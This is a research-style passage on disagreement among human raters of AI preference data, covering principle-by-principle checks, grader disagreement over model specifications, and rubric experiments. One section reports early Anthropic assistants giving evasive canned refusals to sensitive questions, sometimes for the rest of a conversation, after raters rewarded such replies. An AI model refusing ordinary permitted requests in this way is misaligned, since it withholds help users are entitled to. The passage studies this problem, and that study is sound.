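The 79 percent figure mostly reflects how willing participants were to accept responses. They accepted 65 percent of all responses. If every judgment had been an independent draw with a 65 percent chance of acceptance, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more majority-accepted responses. The instructions may have encouraged this willingness by telling participants that there was "no single correct answer" and that they could accept all three.

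Each participant's answers to a prompt cover three possible pairs of responses. The published counts imply that participants accepted both responses in 41 percent of these pairs, neither in 11 percent and exactly one in 48 percent. If they had been forced to choose the better response in each pair, acceptability alone would have settled the choice only about half the time.

But nobody in the study chose a favourite, so it doesn't show how often raters who disagree would accept each other's choice. A rater can find two responses acceptable and still prefer the same one every time, so raters can disagree consistently about a choice that matters little to them. To identify these cases, a developer could ask raters after each choice whether the other response would also have been acceptable.

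Other studies also found many close calls. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people who could mark two answers as equally good did so in 39 of 96 comparisons. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties were most common between models of similar overall strength, with a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the gap in strength. When raters must pick one answer, some of these ties become disagreements.

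A single "tie" option still combines raters who see no important difference with raters who see one and feel torn. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that forced choices hide this distinction, since easy, painful and trivial decisions are all recorded the same way. MultiPref's question about whether to give a gold or a silver necklace has one answer of 356 words and another of 53, and a rater might reasonably not care which wins. The same rater might hesitate over the pet question because they want the assistant to answer what people ask without encouraging cruelty. With separate options for "no important difference" and "strong reasons on both sides", the developer could see which of the two pairs might need a rule.

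## Checking whether the guidelines decide each comparison

Reading disputed pairs shows what raters probably disagreed about, but not whether the guidelines had already answered the question. A developer can check this without relying on the raters by splitting the guidelines into separate principles, judging each pair of responses under one principle at a time, and seeing whether the judgments agree.

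In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) developed this method and applied it to two public datasets. They call the freedom that principles leave to raters "alignment discretion", by analogy with the discretion judges have when the law does not determine a result.

### Consensus, conflict and indifference

For each principle, a judge decides which of the two responses follows it better. The verdict is +1 for one response, −1 for the other, and 0 if neither clearly follows the principle better or the principle is irrelevant. Every pair then belongs to exactly one of three classes:

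- Consensus: at least one principle favours a response, and no principle favours the other.
- Conflict: each response has at least one principle in its favour.
- Indifference: no principle favours either response.

In a pair from Anthropic's harmlessness data, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. In one response, the assistant asks whether it would help to know how belief in God can be good for the friend. In the other, it asks how the user wants to persuade the friend. Buyl and colleagues publish the verdicts for this pair, and three are enough to show the method.

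| Principle | Response it favours | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Balance both sides on controversial political issues | The question about belief in God | +1 |
| Be as helpful to the user as possible | The question about how to persuade | −1 |
| Do not say racist or sexist things | Neither | 0 |

The list contains both a +1 and a −1, so the pair is a conflict. If the guidelines had no principle about helpfulness, the same pair would be a consensus for the question about belief in God. If they had only the principle about racism and sexism, the pair would be an indifference. The class depends on both the principles and the responses.

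Guidelines decide a comparison when their principles agree on the better response (consensus), and leave it open when no principle favors either response (indifference). When principles conflict, the guidelines decide the comparison only if they rank the principles. InstructGPT's evaluation guidelines usually put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness, so they resolve many conflicts. Buyl and colleagues did not use a ranking, but a developer whose guidelines include one should apply it before counting a conflict as a gap.

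### Measuring what raters do with their freedom

Buyl and colleagues define arbitrariness as the share of consensus pairs on which the rater chose the response that the principles count against:

arbitrariness = (consensus pairs on which the rater chose against the principles) / (all consensus pairs on which the rater made a choice)

The measure's name is too harsh, because a rater who consistently rejected a principle for a considered reason would score as more arbitrary than one who chose by tossing a coin.

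For conflicts, they measure what they call supremacy. If two principles favour opposite responses on 50 pairs and the rater's choice matches one of them on 40, that principle has 80 percent supremacy over the other. They then combine these percentages into a ranking of principles, much as chess ratings combine the results of many games.

### Results from two datasets

Neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind it. Buyl and colleagues therefore used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. The 21 principles range from avoiding harm to obeying the user. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged every pair of responses under every principle, in both orders.

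| | Anthropic's harmlessness data | PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 50.7% of pairs | 39.1% of pairs |
| Conflict | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Indifference | 33.0% | 47.4% |
| Arbitrariness of human choices | 28.9% of consensus pairs | 14.4% of consensus pairs |

The paper's text gives the share of pairs in conflict as 15 to 20 percent, but its chart, the source of the shares in the table, shows 13.5 percent for PKU. By either count, these principles did not decide about half of the Anthropic pairs and three fifths of the PKU pairs, and most of those undecided pairs were indifferent. When principles conflict, a rater can still weigh them against each other, but the choice on an indifferent pair is entirely the rater's own.

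In the Anthropic data, when avoiding harm and being helpful favored different responses, raters chose the one favored by avoiding harm about 92 percent of the time. This is unsurprising, since Anthropic had asked these raters which response was more harmful. The figure does not show whether the exceptions came from all raters or from a few who always put helpfulness first.

### Disagreement where the principles agree

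Raters chose against the principles on 28.9 percent of consensus pairs in the Anthropic data, or about 15 percent of all pairs. If two raters had judged each consensus pair and each had independently gone against the principles at this rate, they would have disagreed on 41 percent of consensus pairs (2 × 0.289 × 0.711), which is 21 percent of all pairs. Even if raters also split evenly on every conflict and every indifferent pair, nearly half of all disagreements would be about pairs that the principles already settle, and new rules would do little to reduce those disagreements.

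Each Anthropic pair has only one label, so we can't tell how often raters would disagree with each other on consensus pairs. The consensus pairs on which they would disagree could make up anywhere from 0 to 21 percent of all pairs. The figure would be 0 if all raters went against the principles on the same pairs. For PKU, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 10 percent.

A developer with two or more judgments per pair can skip the assumptions and calculate the agreement rate for each class. If raters disagree as often on consensus pairs as on the others, they may not be following the guidelines, or the judge may have misclassified many pairs.

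### Whether raters who go against the principles are wrong

The raters never saw the 21 principles. A single principle can create a consensus if the others favor neither response, and each of the 21 favored neither on more than half of the pairs. One principle is that an AI should not act as if it had a human identity. A rater who did not consider this and only looked for the more harmful response was following Anthropic's instructions, yet could count as arbitrary.

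In many of the pairs, even the preferred response was also poor. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024), an audit of Anthropic's dataset, examined about 4,200 responses that raters had preferred as less harmful. The auditors classed 43.7 percent as harmful, 44.5 percent as harmless only because the model had failed to answer properly, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question, and 11.8 percent as acceptable. Their standard was fairly strict, since they counted a request for more information as a failure. Even so, general principles probably give raters little help in deciding which of two bad responses is worse.

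GPT-4o's reading of the principles is another source of apparent mistakes. Buyl and colleagues had several models choose the better response in each pair without seeing the principles. On the Anthropic data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the consensus on 9.3 percent of the consensus pairs where it had a preference, and DeepSeek-V3 on 15.6 percent. GPT-4o did so on only 0.65 percent, but it was compared with its own verdicts. Part of the 28.9 percent rate for human raters therefore probably comes from using GPT-4o as the judge.

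Reward models provide a rough test of whether raters just made random mistakes. Two models that Buyl and colleagues trained on the Anthropic labels went against the consensus on about 22 percent of consensus pairs. Random mistakes should largely cancel out over some 44,000 training examples, so a rate this high suggests that raters departed from the principles in consistent ways that the models could learn. The evidence is only suggestive, because the models matched just 75 percent of the human labels they were tested on, and some of the 22 percent may be their own errors.

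The lower arbitrariness on PKU fits the idea that definitions help, since PKU sorts harm into 19 categories and Anthropic left "harm" undefined. But the two datasets also differed in their prompts, responses and raters.

A single wrong verdict can change a pair's class. If GPT-4o reported a preference where there was none in 1 percent of its verdicts, then with 21 verdicts per pair, 19 percent of pairs would contain at least one false preference (1 − 0.99²¹). A false preference would turn an indifferent pair into a consensus, and it could turn a consensus into a conflict.

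A published example may show this happening. A user insists that companies should not hire mentally ill people because they are unreliable. The first response asks whether a person should be "reliable" in a job. The second calls it a really bad idea to hire people with untreated mental health problems for certain types of job. GPT-4o judged the first response better at avoiding harm and professional advice. But it judged the second better under the principle that an AI should never give information unless it is very confident, even though the first response gives no information. Without that odd verdict, the pair would be a consensus.

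### Why adding principles creates conflict

Writing more principles can reduce indifference, but Buyl and colleagues warn that it will probably also increase conflict. Under the definitions, a new principle can turn an indifferent pair into a consensus by giving it its first verdict, but it can also turn a consensus into a conflict by contradicting it. It can never remove a conflict, because the two opposing verdicts are still there.

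For illustration, suppose that each principle applies to one pair in ten, independently of the others, and is equally likely to favour either response. With n principles, the chance of indifference is 0.9ⁿ, the chance of consensus is 2 × (0.95ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ), and the remaining pairs are conflicts.

| Number of principles | Indifference | Consensus | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 37% | 4% |
| 10 | 35% | 50% | 15% |
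| 20 | 12% | 47% | 40% |
| 50 | 1% | 14% | 85% |

In this example, consensus grows at first and then shrinks as the list of principles gets longer. Buyl and colleagues found far less conflict with 21 principles than we would expect from the table, probably because real principles overlap. Principles about equality, human rights and discrimination, for example, tend to apply to the same pairs and favour the same response.

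Deleting or narrowing contentious principles reduces conflict but leaves more pairs to which no principle applies. Ranking the principles avoids this trade-off because it can settle a conflict without removing any of them. Ranking can't help with indifference, because no principle applies to those pairs.

### Principles also need interpretation

All of this assumes that someone can tell which response a principle favours. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles rarely determine how they should be applied, drawing on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation. Before applying a principle, a reader has to decide which features of the case matter, how broadly to take the words, and how much weight to give the principle against others. Adding more principles doesn't remove these decisions, because the reader has to interpret the new ones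 too.

The question about atheism illustrates his point. GPT-4o applied the principle of balancing both sides on "controversial political issues", but another reader might say that the existence of God is not a political issue. That reader would give a verdict of 0, which would change the pair from a conflict to a consensus for the other response under the three principles in the table above.

He and colleagues tested how much interpretation varies when only one principle applies. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and had five open models judge whether responses from real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed on more than half of the cases. For two rules, one about recognising a right to universal equality and the other about showing a desire solely for humanity's benefit, they disagreed on more than 85 percent. Had each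 model decided by coin toss, they would have disagreed on 94 percent.

Anthropic wrote its principles for choosing between two responses, but He and colleagues turned them into requirements for a single response, which probably made these two look worse than they would in a comparison. A judge can reasonably wonder whether a pancake recipe "recognises" universal equality. But most judges comparing two pancake recipes would probably say the principle favours neither.

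The same experiment also counts against the broadest version of Razeghi's claim. For the other 36 rules, all five models gave the same verdict on at least half of the cases. Razeghi accepts that judgment has some constraints. He describes choices against a consensus as misreading or ignoring the text, and nobody could misread a text that allowed every reading. So the disagreement is about how many cases are clear, and some plainly are. In one of Buyl and colleagues' invented examples, one response gives the number 911 and the other says to call the emergency number without giving it, and anyone who understands "be helpful" could choose between them without a theory of interpretation.

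### AI graders who read the same specification

The 2025 stress test of OpenAI's Model Spec suggests that even a long, detailed specification can leave plenty of room for interpretation, as a list of one-line principles does. Three AI graders reached a kappa of only 0.42 when judging five OpenAI models' responses to a set of requests. Zhang and colleagues, a team from Anthropic's fellows programme, Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab, built the requests by pairing values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations.

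Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent of responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, against 35.5 percent for o3 and 36.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude was stricter overall, but this explains only part of the disagreement. If Claude had flagged everything o3 flagged plus some others, the two would have disagreed on about 13 percent of responses. They actually disagreed on 32 percent, so for roughly one in ten of all responses, o3 must have flagged a response that Claude passed.

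In one such case, a user asked for a bank's algorithm for assessing loans. The assistant replied that it had no access to any bank's confidential methods and gave a simplified teaching example. Claude passed the response, but o3 flagged it because it didn't warn that the assistant was not a licensed financial adviser. The graders disagreed about whether the rule on regulated advice covers educational examples, and a clearer definition could settle that.

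In another disagreement, Gemini and Claude relied on different provisions. A user asked the assistant to rewrite their great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis for friends on social media, and the assistant refused. Gemini accepted the refusal, citing a passage that lets the assistant politely push back against requests that run counter to the user's interests. Claude flagged it because the specification allows the assistant to transform text that the user supplies. Defining either provision more carefully might not be enough, because the graders would also need to know which one takes priority.

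OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that models should follow a chain of command that includes the specification itself and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. This order of authority does not help much when both provisions come from OpenAI.

Since Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disagreements to different readings of the text, its wording is a likely cause, but not the only one. The graders came from three companies that train their models differently, and those differences may have affected how each grader interpreted the text. Running every grader twice on the same responses would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

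Requests on which all five OpenAI models failed are better evidence of faults in the specification's text. If the specification allowed any good answer, at least one of five very different responses should have complied. Yet by the graders' majority vote, all five models failed on 9.7 percent of the requests that divided them most, compared with 0.7 percent of those that divided them least. Some of these requests exposed a contradiction. When a risky question could come from a genuine researcher, answering it may break a safety rule, but refusing breaks the instruction to assume good intentions. Zhang and colleagues caution that gaps in the specification may not be the only reason models behave differently.

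On a random sample of the same kind of request, though, a majority of graders approved all five responses 76.1 percent of the time. This can be a problem for preference data, because a specification can establish that each response is allowed without establishing which is better. For example, when a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The graders passed all of these responses, so a rater comparing two of them would get little help from the specification.

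### Asking raters which choices the guidelines permit

Developers can also ask raters directly whether the guidelines decide a comparison. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares the usual forced choice with a format in which raters select every answer they consider reasonable. If a rater can reasonably select both "yes" and "no", the task is underspecified, which a forced choice would hide. In a preference comparison, a rater could mark whether the guidelines permit choosing the first response, the second, or either. This differs from asking which responses are acceptable, as Chua and colleagues did in Malaysia, because a rater may find both responses acceptable and still see that a rule about accuracy requires choosing one.

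This format will miss some gaps. Raters who interpret "helpful" differently may each be sure that the guidelines permit only one choice. When two raters each mark a different choice as the only one permitted, someone has to reread the guidelines and decide whether one rater misread them or they support both readings.

The developer should do the principle-by-principle check with the guidelines that the raters had, including any advice from chat rooms or feedback. The judges should not see which response the raters chose, or they may find a principle to justify it. With ten principles and 200 pairs, each judge has to give 2,000 verdicts, so a model may have to do the first pass. Two people can then check a random sample of the model's verdicts, along with every pair whose class depends on a single verdict.

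## Rewriting the guidelines and measuring agreement again

Checking pairs against the guidelines suggests which comparisons the guidelines leave open, but the result depends on how the person checking interprets them. A more direct test is to rewrite the guidelines and see whether raters then agree more often on the same pairs. Only the guidelines should change in this test, whereas the HelpSteer2 project changed other things at the same time.

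### Designing the test

As described earlier, the developer can give the same pairs to two random groups of raters, one with the old guidelines and one with the new. Two raters in each group judge each pair. If agreement is 70 percent under the old guidelines and the developer wants to detect a rise to 75, the number of pairs needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] / (a₂ − a₁)²

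a₁ and a₂ are the two agreement rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 pairs, which require about 5,000 judgments. Somewhat fewer pairs may be enough, because pairs that are hard under one version tend to be hard under the other. If 30 percent of pairs produced agreement in one group but not the other, the developer would need about 930 pairs.

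Testing only the pairs that a new rule covers requires far fewer pairs. Suppose the rule covers a quarter of all pairs and raises agreement on them from 60 to 80 percent. Overall agreement rises by only five points, but about 80 covered pairs would be enough to detect the 20-point rise. The developer has to decide which pairs the rule covers before seeing any results. Testing some uncovered pairs is also useful, because if agreement rises on them too, the new text may simply have made raters more careful.

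These calculations account only for chance in which pairs were chosen. With two or three raters per group, the difference could also come from who the raters happened to be, so the developer should spread the work over many people.

Raters tested both before and after a change in the guidelines may also agree more the second time because they have had practice or remember the pairs. A comparison group that judges the pairs twice under the old guidelines shows how large this effect is. If the new guidelines come with a training session, the comparison group needs one of the same length, with the same opportunity to discuss cases. Discussion alone can raise agreement a great deal, as it may have done for OpenAI's researchers in the summarization project.

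### Detailed guidelines for hate speech

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, but each group had different instructions.

| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
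| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Agreement was no higher in the third group, whose members were asked to apply criteria instead of their own feelings but had only a short definition to go by. The detailed guidelines raised agreement by about 20 points. The first and third groups also tended to disagree about the same posts, which suggests that people with little guidance used their personal views even when asked to apply criteria.

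The 73.9 percent agreement is close to InstructGPT's 72.6 percent, but it represents much less agreement beyond chance. The published figures imply that about four in five posts received the same label, so two people would have agreed on roughly two thirds of posts by chance.

The experiment also limits how much of the disagreement could have been slips. People with the detailed guidelines still disagreed about 6 percent of the time. If both groups slipped equally often, slips can explain at most about 6 of the 26 points of disagreement in the group that gave personal views. The other 20 points needn't all be firm differences of opinion. Some people may have had no settled view of a post and made up an answer, which they wouldn't have needed to do with the detailed guidelines.

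Rewriting the guidelines may raise agreement less for preference comparisons than for hate speech labels. Raters applying a hate speech policy answer one question about one post, while raters comparing two responses often have to weigh accuracy, tone and usefulness against each other.

### Judging helpfulness and harm separately

Guidelines can ask raters to judge each quality separately, so that they don't have to weigh one against another. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives a well-organised answer, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The first is more helpful and the second is safer, so a rater who has to pick the better response overall must decide which quality matters more.

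Dai and colleagues collected both overall preferences and separate judgments of helpfulness and safety on responses from the first round of their project. Crowdworkers agreed 61.65 percent of the time on overall preference, 69.00 percent on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety. Researchers who inspected a tenth of the work approved at least 90 percent of the separate judgments, compared with under 80 percent of the overall ones.

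The result fits the idea that raters had been resolving conflicts between helpfulness and safety differently. But Dai and colleagues report the rates without margins of error, and by the formula above, reliably detecting the smaller of the two gains would take about 1,500 pairs. The questions also differ, and raters may find it easier to say which response is safer than which is better, even when helpfulness and safety don't conflict.

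When raters judge helpfulness and safety separately, someone still has to decide how much each should count. In *Safe RLHF*, the developer makes that decision instead of the raters, by setting a limit on harm and training the model to be as helpful as possible within it. Raters still disagreed on about a third of the separate comparisons. If their disagreements about helpfulness and safety were independent, two raters would give the same answers to both questions on about 46 percent of pairs (0.69 × 0.6653).

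### Experts with detailed rubrics

More detailed instructions do not always produce high agreement, even among experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three psychiatrists practised and discussed their differences in a 90-minute session. They then scored 360 chatbot responses to messages about mental health on eight qualities, using a five-point scale with a written description of each score.

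Agreement was still poor. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and close to 0 when the scores barely depend on which response they are judging. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities. The psychiatrists disagreed most on responses about hallucinations and suicide, and least on those about ADHD.

Agreement was lowest on how clearly a response set out the limits of what an AI can offer. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 responses that the more lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave 163 a 2.

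The researchers doubt that more calibration would help, because they think the psychiatrists hold different philosophies of care. They also warn that longer discussion could lead experts to conform to the group. The interviews suggest that the psychiatrists' differing views were stable, although nobody scored the same response twice.

But the study did not test a rewritten rubric. Specifying whether a high score requires an explicit reminder might have brought the two psychiatrists' scores much closer together, even if neither changed their mind about how a chatbot should behave. The low correlations also partly reflect how strict each psychiatrist was. Strictness would matter less in a preference comparison, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same response.

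Another project reached much higher agreement on a similar subject. VERA-MH tests how safely chatbots respond to users who may be at risk of suicide. According to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians using an early rubric gave matching ratings only 36 to 48 percent of the time, depending on what they were judging. The team later narrowed and reorganised the questions. In its validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians filled in a form with 30 items, each with its own brief guidance. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 among calibrated clinicians.

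The clinicians were also calibrated, and the two figures measure agreement differently, so this was not a clean test of the rubric. Still, agreement of 0.77 shows that clinicians can apply a shared standard to conversations about suicide, though they may not all think the standard describes good care.

In HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations, physicians answer even narrower questions: they mark whether a response meets one written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Nearly all cases had two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. They marked the criterion as met in 77 percent of judgments, so chance agreement was high. Together, these figures imply a kappa a little under 0.4, which is lower than the roughly 0.45 that InstructGPT's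 raters reached on a much broader question.

Some of the 34 criteria were much harder to meet than others, but physicians disagreed about all of them at similar rates. Differences between criteria explained 15.8 percent of the variation in physicians' verdicts and at most 6.9 percent of the variation in disagreement. Replacing the criteria that had the most disagreement with ones like those that had the least would therefore not improve agreement much. Rewriting all of them might still help if they share a weakness.

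One possible weakness is that a criterion doesn't specify whether an implied answer counts. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that also uses detailed rubrics, reports that difficult cases often involve plausible responses that leave something implicit, such as when a patient should seek emergency care. Two physicians could agree that a response must include this advice and still disagree about whether "see a doctor if it gets worse" is enough.

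### Supplying missing context

Sometimes the prompt lacks information that graders need. A separate panel of physicians had tagged some of HealthBench's prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Borgohain and Mariathas found that graders disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases when the prompt lacked context or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed on 13.4 percent when the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2 percent when there was no uncertainty.

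If supplying the missing details brought disagreement on the first kind of case down to the level of the others, disagreement across all 8,526 tagged cases would fall from about 19 to 13 percent. That would be a substantial gain, but about two thirds of the disagreement would remain. This is only an estimate, because nobody supplied the details and measured agreement again, and vague prompts may differ from clear ones in other ways that make their responses harder to judge.

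In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) show how much context can matter in principle. They built a dataset in which each pair of responses comes with two contexts that favour opposite choices. In one example, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response emphasises nutrition and history, and the other profits and the restaurant trade. A student writing for a nutrition class should prefer the first, while a student preparing for a business competition should prefer the second.

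When people judged 100 pairs using a short statement of what mattered, they matched the intended answer 97 percent of the time. With a longer description of the user's situation, they matched it 95 percent of the time on another 100 pairs. Pitis and colleagues contrast these results with the roughly 65 percent agreement that other studies report for ordinary preference data.

The gap between 65 and 97 percent does not measure the effect of adding context to ordinary pairs. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the dataset's pairs so that the context would decide between them, then filtered out unclear cases. The paper's authors, who knew how the dataset worked, checked the pairs themselves and did not measure how often people agreed on the same pairs without context.

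A test on real conversations gave smaller gains. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 propose a likely criterion for each of 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' responses. Given these criteria, nine models predicted the users' choices more accurately, by about 1 to 8 percentage points. GPT-4 had to guess what each user wanted, so the users' real reasons might have helped more.

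A developer can test whether describing the user improves agreement by adding a sentence about the user to a random half of the prompts and comparing agreement on the two halves. If agreement is higher with the added sentences, clearer prompts may improve it more than longer guidelines would.

### The case of evasive answers

Guidelines can also have gaps that cause no disagreement between raters. Anthropic's early helpful and harmless models often answered sensitive questions with canned replies such as "I can't answer that". Once a user had said something objectionable, a model could keep doing this for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (2022) explains that Anthropic's crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful messages.

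The crowdworkers may have understood the question correctly. Anthropic had asked them which reply was more harmful, and a canned refusal to discuss robbing a bank harms nobody. Suppose the other reply also refused but explained why robbery hurts people. A worker who found both replies equally harmless couldn't use harm alone to decide which was better. A worker who thought any discussion of robbery carried some risk would have reason to prefer the canned reply.

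For later tests, Anthropic added a rule that when two replies were similarly harmless, crowdworkers should choose the more "nuanced, transparent and thoughtful" one over the more evasive one. The rule seems to have changed which models did well. A model trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless received much closer harmlessness scores than in earlier tests. The second model's score even fell late in training. Anthropic suspects that this model was becoming more evasive, which crowdworkers now counted against it.

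Other changes could have contributed. The new crowdworkers came from a different company, Surge AI. The researchers also suggest that asking for the more harmful reply in the original task may have encouraged evasiveness.

The new rule applied only to the tests. Anthropic still trained reward models on human judgments of harm from the earlier period, so those models probably continued to favour evasive replies. For its new assistants, Anthropic replaced those judgments with a model's choices based on written principles. According to *Constitutional AI*, these assistants were almost never evasive.

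The paper doesn't report agreement rates under the old and new instructions. But if every crowdworker had preferred canned replies, agreement would have been perfect despite the problem, which showed up in the trained models' behaviour. A developer who looks for gaps only among disputed pairs could miss one like this, so reading some of the unanimous pairs is useful too.

### Groups that write their own rules

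Two groups of raters may each reach high agreement on the same task by following different rules. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Common Law Annotations* with six teams of two researchers. Each team started from the same one-line definitions and wrote guidelines for scoring chatbot replies on a five-point scale for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness.

In two of the teams, members scored 50 replies separately, discussed their disagreements for up to 30 minutes, then scored the same replies again in a new order. They repeated this until their average kappa reached 0.7, then started again with 50 new replies. Both teams reached the target twice, although their agreement fell when they first moved to new replies.

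Yet researchers agreed more with their own teammate than with members of the other team. On information content, one team scored how specific a reply was, while the other considered how many sentences it had and whether its facts were correct. Both rules were workable, but a long, vague reply could score badly under the first and well under the second. We would expect this if discussion led each team to adopt its own conventions.

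The other four teams saw new replies in every round, and none reached 0.7. Two of them judged humanlikeness from the reply alone, so a reply that copied the user's message could get a high score. The other two took the conversation into account and gave such a reply a low score.

Lee and colleagues then gave each team's guidelines to crowdworkers, who had first reached a kappa above 0.7 with the researchers in a trial. The table shows kappa between crowdworkers on the main set of 400 replies.

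| Guidelines used by the crowdworkers | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both used the first strict team's | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both used the second strict team's | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One used each strict team's | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Same guidelines, average for the other four teams | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Different guidelines, average for the other four teams | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

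Different guidelines reduced agreement most clearly on humanlikeness. They made little difference on average to the last four teams' agreement on appropriateness, probably because most people already have a similar idea of whether a reply makes sense.

Agreement was often low even when crowdworkers used the same guidelines. The first strict team had reached its target, but crowdworkers following its guidelines had a kappa of 0.09 on information content. The written guidelines apparently failed to convey much of what the two researchers had worked out together. A developer who tests new guidelines only on the people who wrote them could therefore badly overestimate how well the guidelines will work.

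Only two teams reached high agreement, and all the researchers were authors of the paper, so the experiment can't show how often teams diverge. But there is a similar pattern in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), in which clinicians wrote their own rubrics for judging clinical notes produced by an AI system. The study compared the rubrics' rankings of the same notes using tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The median tau between two clinicians' rubrics ranged from 0.38 to 0.57 across experiments. If there were no ties, two rubrics with these values would put a pair of notes in the same order about 69 to 79 percent of the time, close to the usual agreement rates for preference data.

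### Whether a new rule removed errors or replaced choices

A rule can raise agreement without making anyone's judgment more accurate, as in the UCLA project on television violence. In the hate speech experiment, the detailed guidelines gave raters one definition to apply, and a different definition might have produced equally high agreement on different labels.

A developer can check for this by testing two opposite rules. For the user who asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one version of the guidelines could tell raters to favour a response that answers the question as asked, and another could tell them to favour a response that rejects hitting animals. Suppose agreement rises to 90 percent under both versions, but the response raters prefer under one is the opposite of the response they prefer under the other. This would show that raters can apply either rule, but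 it would give no reason to prefer one rule to the other. The developer's choice of rule would then decide a question that raters used to decide for themselves.

Factual errors are easier to check because the developer can compare raters' choices with the facts. If a new rule requires raters to look up statistics, the developer can put invented statistics in some responses and measure how often raters with and without the rule reject those responses. A higher rejection rate among raters with the rule would show that it had removed errors.

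Where there is no such check, the developer can ask some raters which response in each pair is better under the guidelines, and then which one they would choose themselves. If raters agree on the first question but disagree on the second as much as before, the rule has changed what they record but not their preferences. Answering the first question might influence the second answer, so half of these raters should get the questions in the opposite order.

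Repeated comparisons can show whether the new guidelines reduced settled disagreement or only made raters more consistent in their own choices. Suppose that under the old guidelines raters agree with each other 70 percent of the time and repeat their own choices 80 percent of the time. With the earlier correction for noise, settled disagreement is then about 17 percent of pairs. If agreement rises to 75 percent under the new guidelines and repeat consistency stays at 80 percent, settled disagreement falls to about 8 percent. But if repeat consistency also rises, to 90 percent, the estimate is about 19 percent. Raters would then be contradicting themselves less often, but their settled disagreement would be about the same as before, and the guidelines would still need a rule for the question that divided them.

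## Testing whether disagreement follows raters' values

A new rule can lead raters to make the same choices without changing what they think, so a developer may still want to know why they disagreed before it. Suppose a user hated a friend's birthday present and asks for help writing a note that says they loved it. One response writes the note, and the other suggests thanking the friend without lying. A rater who picks the second may think lying is wrong, or may prefer its shorter wording. The rater may also take "helpful" to mean good for the user in the long run, while another rater takes it to mean doing what the user asked.

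A developer can separate these explanations with a series of pairs, but not with just one. A rater who objects to white lies should choose the honest response whether the lie is about a haircut or a dinner, and whether the honest response is longer or shorter. A rater who likes brevity should switch to the dishonest response when the honest one is longer. Raters might also choose consistently because they read the question differently, so the developer has to ask them what they took it to mean. If two raters give the same answer and still choose differently, a difference in reading probably isn't the cause. The developer can also ask raters in a separate survey whether white lies are acceptable, and check whether their answers predict their choices.

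### Terms for the pair, the group and the rater

Researchers often look for such patterns with a multilevel model, which separates several sources of variation and allows for the fact that the same people judge many items. For the white-lie pairs, it could take this form:

log odds that rater j chooses the honest response in pair i = pair(i) + group(j) + rater(j) + rater-by-pair(i, j)

- The pair term measures how attractive the honest response in that pair is to raters in general.
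- The group term measures how much more often people of one age, religion or country choose honesty than others do.
- The rater term measures how far one person departs from the rest of their group.
- The rater-by-pair term measures how far a person departs from their own usual leaning on one particular pair.

The developer has to code each choice by what the chosen response does. If the outcome were "chose the response on the left", the rater term would measure each rater's habit of picking the left response.

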